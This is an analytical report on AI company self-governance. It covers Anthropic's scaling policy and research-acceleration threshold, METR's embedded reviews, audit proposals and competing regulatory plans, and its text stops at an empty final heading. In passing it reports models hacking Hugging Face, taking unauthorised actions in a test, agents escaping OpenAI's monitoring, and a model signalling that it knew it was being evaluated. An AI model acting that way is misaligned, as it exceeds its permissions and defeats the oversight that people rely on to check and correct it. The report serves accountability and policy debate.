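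In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. That charge is too strong if it means Anthropic violated a rule, because the company had always said it would revise the policy. But the old promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold when competition made it hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it before that happened.

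The next test of the policy was the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic considers it met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is automating the research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so models that had been getting 9 times better each year by some measure would now have to get about 81 times better in a year.

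Anthropic has found this threshold hard to apply. In February Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of it, but noted that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached it. It revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold isn't met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow progress by as much.

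On November 10, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published a system card stating that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

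The announcement is some evidence, though not very strong, that a company will report bad news about itself. The law punishes companies that mislead investors in such filings, and investors may not have seen faster research as bad news. The finding also didn't oblige Anthropic to pause. The old policy would have required it to stop if it crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. Under the current policy, the finding leads instead to security projects, closer logging of AI development and, for heavily redacted reports, outside review.

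Anthropic then chose to slow down. On November 30 Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to secure the model's weights better and improve alignment, so that the model more reliably behaves as its developers intend. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei calls this waiting period a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

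OpenAI's closest comparable decision was to pause some training for two weeks in August because its models had hacked Hugging Face (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It then added monitoring tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and stop the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

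The November delay was more deliberate, but it is just as hard to verify. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and already planned to use its computers for later stages of training. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause this public. That is plausible, and the evaluators now working inside Anthropic could perhaps check. Amodei has published the delay's length and purpose, but an outsider would also need the original schedule and the standard the next model has to meet.

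The delay also doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much with its new shareholders. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently didn't panic, though the rise doesn't show that they liked the delay, since share prices move for many reasons.

### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

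The argument for self-judgment applies to all AI companies, not just Anthropic. At SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, Stelling and colleagues studied the twelve companies that published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They wrote 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and scored every framework on each criterion from 0 to 100 percent. They gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important, and marked frameworks down for phrases such as "we may consider". Two other researchers reviewed all the scores.

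Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 and Cohere came last with 8. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
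| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Almost none of the companies had a process for discovering kinds of risk they hadn't already thought of. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Their plans for loss of control were mostly research directions. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a role similar to an executive risk officer.

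The researchers read only the companies' frameworks, so the scores don't measure how safe the companies are. A company with careful staff scores badly if its document is thin, while good written promises earn a high score even if the company ignores them. The researchers checked whether a framework contained a process but didn't judge the quality of that process. They also set a deliberately demanding benchmark for a young industry. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third, and the study scored an Anthropic policy that the company replaced in February.

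But this view depends on the documents, since they are supposed to let outsiders hold a company to its word. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the commitments are too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept them. The table also weakens Amodei's argument. If competition spread good practices quickly, the median score would be close to the score for the best practices combined, but in governance it is 55 points lower. The other companies could have appointed a risk officer, as Anthropic did, without a scientific breakthrough.

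### Judging one's own cause

The people who sign Anthropic's Risk Reports also run a business that gains from a release. The policy's main internal check is that the board and the Trust must also give approval when marginal risk matters. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the listing documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. He also concluded from them that Anthropic would admit evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay announced a month later went further than he expected.

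A company can also change its test after seeing the result, or just before. In July 2025, xAI had a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, and that the final version, published in August, no longer contained them. Anthropic at least publishes a log of its changes, with reasons. But outsiders can't always tell whether a change was justified or merely convenient, especially when the company is close to crossing the threshold it wrote.

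Goals that a company sets and grades itself have the same problem on a smaller scale. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks by January 2027 that did at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. In October it announced that it had succeeded early. A goal with a date and a comparison is much better than a promise to take safety seriously, and few of the twelve frameworks offer anything as definite. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared the result itself.

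In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in Tech Policy Press, Dave Karpf (2026) discusses Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development. He grants that Amodei is sincere but argues that this doesn't help much. In Karpf's view, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them whenever they hinder it. He compares voluntary monitoring to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and notes that supervisors sit inside banks only because governments require it.

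The February rewrite supports Karpf's point about revision. His charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself fits less well with the November essay, in which Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. A six-week delay is also an odd way to seek an advantage over rivals, unless the publicity outweighs the losses from waiting.

The harshest criticism came on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised, accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, lobbying for rules that serve its own interests, and having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". *Anthropic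 Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but also Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI development to go faster.

The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, but "quietly" is unfair because the company published the new policy with a post explaining it. The verdict is harder to assess because the statement gives no test for a safe AI company. Anthropic's written framework scored highest of the twelve, but only 34 percent. The statement's organisers single the company out because it presents itself as the safe one. That is a reason to hold it to its word, but it doesn't make its models more dangerous than a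 rival's.

Amodei answers the accusation of racing in his November essay. He denies that his strategy is to hurry so that safe AI arrives before the unsafe kind. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Readers have to take the last promise on trust, because he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

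Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI defends letting developers judge themselves as a permanent arrangement. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are good enough. OpenAI wrote in June that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules and safeguards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

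## The case for independent reviewers inside the company

If third parties are to decide which safety arguments are good enough, as Anthropic's policy recommends, they need to see those arguments in full. One of the thresholds in that policy is a doubling in the pace of progress. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

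Outsiders know about the difference because METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had read the private version. Supporters of inside review want this to become routine. A few trusted reviewers would see the confidential evidence, test it and publish their conclusions, and everyone else would rely on them instead of the company.

Anthropic accepts the argument. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it explains that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. A public document also rarely shows exactly how a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

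### What an auditor would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed plan for such reviews. It proposes a market of private auditors, both for-profit and nonprofit. Several contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now review AI companies, so they have a professional interest in the idea.

An auditor would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended harmful behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would check whether the company's claims are true and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

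The audit covers the whole company, including its computing hardware, safety decision-making and internal use of AI, so it would cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face hack. Auditors therefore need access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting the most sensitive material by showing it to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

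They also want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. Suppose an auditor had approved GPT-6 Astra at its launch on the assumption that a person would start and supervise each task. The approval would have lapsed on September 29, when OpenAI launched its always-on agents.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the proposal grades them by "AI Assurance Level", or AAL.

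1. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly vouch for the properties of a particular system.
2. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor can draw conclusions about risk across the company.
3. AAL-3 continues in the same direction, with the auditor taking still less for granted. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
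4. AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

In the imaginary safety case, a classifier stopped 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests. At the first level, an auditor might check that count against the company's records and repeat the test. At the second, the auditor might also choose new requests, ask the engineers whether they had discarded any earlier results, and find out that the classifier and the monitor behind it were trained on the same sample attacks. The auditor could rule out that the company had hidden a failed test only at the fourth level. No one can carry out a fourth-level audit today, so every audit now possible assumes that the company isn't lying about something important.

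The proposal would address the risk of lazy or friendly auditors by creating a nonprofit to oversee them, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Auditors would also have to disclose financial ties and wait before taking a job at a company they had audited.

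### The arrangements now in place

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

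These terms are better than earlier ones. When METR reviewed several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could withdraw partway through. As late as October, Anthropic had the right to veto a METR review of another part of its August report, because the two had agreed on the terms before the new policy. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything.

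OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work as embedded assessors, each within an agreed scope.

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, extends the practice to more of the industry. On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The common minimum standards for internal controls that those auditors will apply are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

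| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Auditors under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| Who pays | METR takes no cash, but Anthropic supplies free use of its models | METR takes no cash from AI companies | The company that hires the auditor |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | A scope agreed with each assessor | Left to each company and its auditor |
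| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Left to each company and its auditor |
| Freedom to publish | No veto for Anthropic | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays | Left to each company and its auditor |
| Power to stop a training run or release | None | None | None announced |

In all three arrangements the company chooses its own reviewer, and no reviewer is known to have the power to stop anything. Reviewers can embarrass the company or persuade it.

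Persuasion has worked at least once. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also found that, when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. The same month, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as Astra.

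### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has twice this year reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models pose little risk by automating AI research. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) agreed but found the evidence in the report inadequate. It criticised Anthropic's survey of staff about their use of the model for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had had only the report, but other evidence, such as its own tests of the model, led it to agree.

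METR reached a similar verdict on the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

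METR published that review on November 5 together with a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work inside the company lasted from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and Anthropic showed it data on training methods, computing power and unreleased models.

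METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR concluded from everything it had seen that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

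Anthropic's threshold is two, well inside that range, so the measurement can't show whether the company had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Five days after the study appeared, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR may deserve some of the credit for the announcement, but Anthropic had told investors earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

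### The missing evidence

Readers of the November study can't check most of this reasoning. METR disclosed at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might keep research from accelerating further. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.

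METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and to say whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. This right is valuable because readers at least know how much is missing. In March, when Anthropic made five redactions in a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) could reassure readers that the redacted passages would not have added much to the public's understanding of the risk, but it could not give that reassurance in November.

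Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. A detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help rivals do it, which could worsen the danger METR was studying. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would remove the same pages, so an outsider can't tell which motive is behind the redactions. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report. He also backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest.

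Six weeks before the study appeared, Cotra (2026) argued for a much higher standard of openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She wrote that outsiders will have to trust that reviewers aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust the reviewers' judgment on hard scientific questions. If the evidence is public, companies can learn from each other's methods, scientists who gain little from faster AI can join the debate, and other experts can tell a good reviewer from a lenient one. METR's report on Anthropic falls well short of this standard, mostly because of decisions Anthropic made.

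### How independent and how capable

When the evidence is secret, a lot depends on who the reviewers are. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a RAND Corporation programme, to a foundation whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time.

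These ties would worry a financial auditor, and Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. But METR's published work is evidence of its independence. METR has written that one Anthropic report didn't support its own conclusion and that another may have missed a crossed threshold, and a captured reviewer would have had good reason to leave out both criticisms. METR also announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could survive losing one company's goodwill. Access would be harder to replace, and a reviewer can soften a sentence to keep access without anyone outside noticing.

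Gyges's complaint about numbers is harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. The November study dealt with one question and took roughly half a year of one person's working time, spread over a small team. In an older note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied having claimed to audit anyone or to provide "meaningful oversight". A handful of people inside a company can investigate a few topics well, but they can't follow all of its decisions.

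More staff would not solve every problem of competence, because the tests are becoming less informative. Apollo Research reported in October that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than earlier models. But the model also mentioned far more often that it might be under evaluation, so Apollo was less confident that the good behaviour was real. In one test the model wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". It also came close to the maximum score on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, so Apollo can learn little from those tests about how much more it can do.

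### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who will talk to them. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

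The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts don't fully contradict each other. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the rules don't allow. To decide who is right, someone would have to read the messages and compare them with OpenAI's policy, and no neutral body has that task either.

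Whoever is right, the case points to a risk in inside review. Much of what METR learned at Anthropic came from conversations with staff. Employees who are unsure which conversations could get them fired will probably say less, and the reviewer may never learn what they left out. Companies could reduce this risk by writing down what staff may tell a reviewer and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

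### Does checking the claims settle the question?

Anthropic's statement that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two would have passed a simple check, because the company's private central estimate was below two. METR went further, objecting that the wording told readers too little. In its review of the February report, METR thought the conclusion was true but the argument for it was bad. That matters because a company that goes ahead on poor evidence hasn't justified its decision, even if the risk later turns out to have been low.

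But these reviews assessed the size of the risk. Suppose METR had full access and established that a training run carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. It would still have to ask whether the expected benefits justified that risk, and whether a two-month delay would have halved it. Access would help METR answer the second question, but answering the first requires a standard for acceptable risk.

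Under the January proposal, auditors would take their standards from company policies, regulations and industry practice. But the state laws contain no test of justification. The company frameworks are vague about how much risk is acceptable, so an auditor's finding that a company followed its framework means little. Cotra adds that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too imprecise to verify. She would rather reviewers investigate the risks themselves than check what companies have written.

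### "Who Can Say No?"

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from October, would have outsiders review the decision itself. It calls for every company to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can stop a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

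A valid answer has to contain a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has no such stop has to admit it. "Our safety board reviews every major release" would fail on all four counts. A company might pass by naming the executive who has been able to halt any training run since March 1, reporting that three of her fourteen decisions changed after a challenge, and describing a drill in which outside observers watched staff stop a run. An incomplete answer wouldn't count, and the public would be told so.

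A written record of each important decision, begun before the company acts, would support the public answers. It would list who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the company could still reverse course. An outside supervisor, neither paid by the company nor answerable to it, would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. If something went badly wrong, reviewers would publicly examine whether the company had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left the critics alone. They would judge the decision by what people knew when they made it, so a reasonable decision that turned out badly could still pass.

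This is closer to adjudication than anything METR does at Anthropic, but it mostly tests procedure. A company could record a warning, answer it with weak reasons and go ahead. The supervisor would need a view on what counts as a good reason, and the four requirements don't provide one.

The supervisor is also meant to have the power to stop a decision, and Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three steps towards this. Companies would first publish their answers, which any of them could do alone. They would then give an outsider the power to stop decisions by contract, and finally legislators would write that power into law. Until then, the supervisor could stop only a company that had agreed to it, and the company could decline to renew the contract.

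## The case for a body that can refuse permission

Legislators could give a supervisor the power to stop a training run or release whether or not the company agrees. Supporters point out that without that power, the developer decides and a reviewer such as METR only comments on the decision.

A refusal could also help developers who would like to be careful. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, saying that its competitors might not pause too. A body with authority over every leading developer in a country could make all of them wait, so that none fell behind the others by waiting. Neither a single company nor an evaluator working inside one can arrange that.

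By mid-July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all published plans for outside bodies with some power over frontier models. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares the plans by the institutions they imitate. Dario Amodei modelled his on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Demis Hassabis chose the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers, and Sam Altman chose the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

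### Anthropic's agency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI at its current stage to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if they are badly designed or run. He wants frontier models to be tested and audited, and the government to block or reverse the release of any that don't meet high safety standards.

The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, applies to developers whose models need more than 10^25 computing operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with $200 million in revenue and a $700 million research budget would fall outside the rules, however capable its model. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense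 later.

Developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted version would publish a review of it. A government agency would then look for any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
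- The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic offers legislators several options for restraining the agency. One would require the agency to sue for every remedy, with temporary orders available for imminent dangers. Another would forbid it from acting on its own assessment of a risk.

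This is much weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, but Anthropic's framework doesn't make a developer wait for approval. And if legislators adopted the second restraint, the agency would depend heavily on the evaluator. If the agency's own scientists discovered that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and the evaluator had missed it, the agency could object to the evaluator's qualifications, time or access. But if those were adequate, it couldn't act on what its scientists had found.

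In October Anthropic took a draft bill to Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. A judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

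An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the June framework, but the word "imminent" makes a large difference. Suppose an evaluator estimates a 2 percent chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic within three years. Many people would call that a significant risk of catastrophe, but it would be hard to call it imminent. The bill would also override some state AI laws. In June, Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework.

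### Hassabis's standards body

FINRA is a private organisation that the brokerage industry pays for and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a similar body for AI, funded mostly by the industry. He argues that it would need large sums to hire excellent technical staff and pay for the computing power that testing requires.

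The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not people could download it. The start-up outside Anthropic's rules would therefore come under this body if its model scored high enough. Testers would look for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, attempts to get around safety guardrails, and signs of deception. They would write the tests with the companies' help at first, and later write secret ones so that developers couldn't tune their models to pass.

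Companies would begin by submitting models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if it judged one necessary. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to have a majority-independent board and to be at work before the end of 2026.

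"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a company could hand over its model a week before launch and still comply. Hassabis doesn't explain what happens if the testers don't finish in time. If a late review counted as approval, a company could get approved by submitting something too complicated to review before the deadline. Counting it as refusal would mean that a shortage of testers could stop releases across the industry. His plan also gives a company no way to appeal if its model fails.

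The idea quickly found support. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its backers, and reports that Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who generally opposes anything like licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering such a body, under the SEC. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood why Hassabis wanted to start with voluntary tests, but asked for a precise plan for making them mandatory and for independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Without such a plan, the body might never gain the power to refuse permission.

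### Altman's international forum

Altman set out his plan in the Financial Times at the start of July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his main proposal, a US-led forum that would set standards and provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks". Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology. He wrote that the forum could also guard against commercial pressures that lead to "unsafe racing". Reece (2026) quotes another passage, in which Altman insists that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules".

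Altman gives much less detail than the other two. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question, because inspectors can examine an enrichment plant but learn little from looking at a data centre. The IAEA is also an odd model for a body that refuses permission. It checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons and reports what it finds, but national regulators decide whether a reactor may operate. An AI forum built the same way would need national bodies beneath it to grant or refuse permission.

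| | Anthropic's agency (June framework) | Hassabis's standards body | Altman's forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developers above 10^25 operations, with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | Models above benchmark thresholds, from any country | Participating countries and companies |
| Trigger | Six-monthly risk reports, plus system cards for some new models | A planned release | Open |
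| Test | No significant risk of catastrophic harm after safeguards | Passing the body's assessments | The forum's standards, still to be written |
| Time limit | None for the agency | Submission up to 30 days before release | Open |
| Funding | Public or pooled money among the options for evaluators | Mostly industry | Open |
| Appeal | Fast review by a court | Open | Open |
| Sanction | Fines, a ban on new releases, limits on existing models | None at first, later exclusion from the US market | Loss of access to the technology |

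Critics outside the companies wanted the international plan to go further. The companies had made a similar offer at the June G7 summit, and Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised governments to accept it if civil society helped write the standards and someone could enforce them. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, grants that a US-led forum would be better than leaving every country to improvise. But she and her fellow writers want a global agency, because they don't think a few companies or powerful states should direct the technology.

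### Permission to train

All three plans focus on release, so they would mostly miss harm during training or internal use. Anthropic's framework partly covers internal use, because risk reports must include any substantially riskier models that only its staff use. But the framework's remedies mostly concern deployment.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, proposed in 2025 that governments extend their control over training in stages. Some already required, or planned to require, developers to notify them of training runs above a compute threshold. Governments could next ask for a risk assessment before the run, and then require their approval for it to start. Data centres would report how customers use their chips, which would make a large undeclared run hard to hide. Belfield would also require approval before release, and would have an international agency certify each country's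 rules. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips.

A regulator has to decide whether to approve a training run before there is a model to test. It could examine the company's forecasts, the behaviour of its previous model, its protection against theft and its plan for stopping the run. It could also approve the run in parts. For example, a company might train with a quarter of the planned computing power, test the unfinished model, and need a second approval to continue only if the model did better than forecast on certain dangerous tasks. This would take some time, but much less than would be lost if the problem were discovered at the end.

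OpenAI has also asked governments to set shared "safety bars" that would apply before release and define when and how development should slow or stop. It would put meeting those bars ahead of faster progress, but it hasn't published numbers for them.

Amodei called for mandatory testing in his November essay, and Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research comes at a stage that release rules don't cover. If legislators made such a wait compulsory, an outside body could test the model during it. But the wait is one company's experiment and gives outsiders no right to test the model, and two weeks is a short time to test a model that may behave differently when it suspects a test. In an earlier essay, Amodei allowed for stronger measures if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes.

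### Washington's voluntary review

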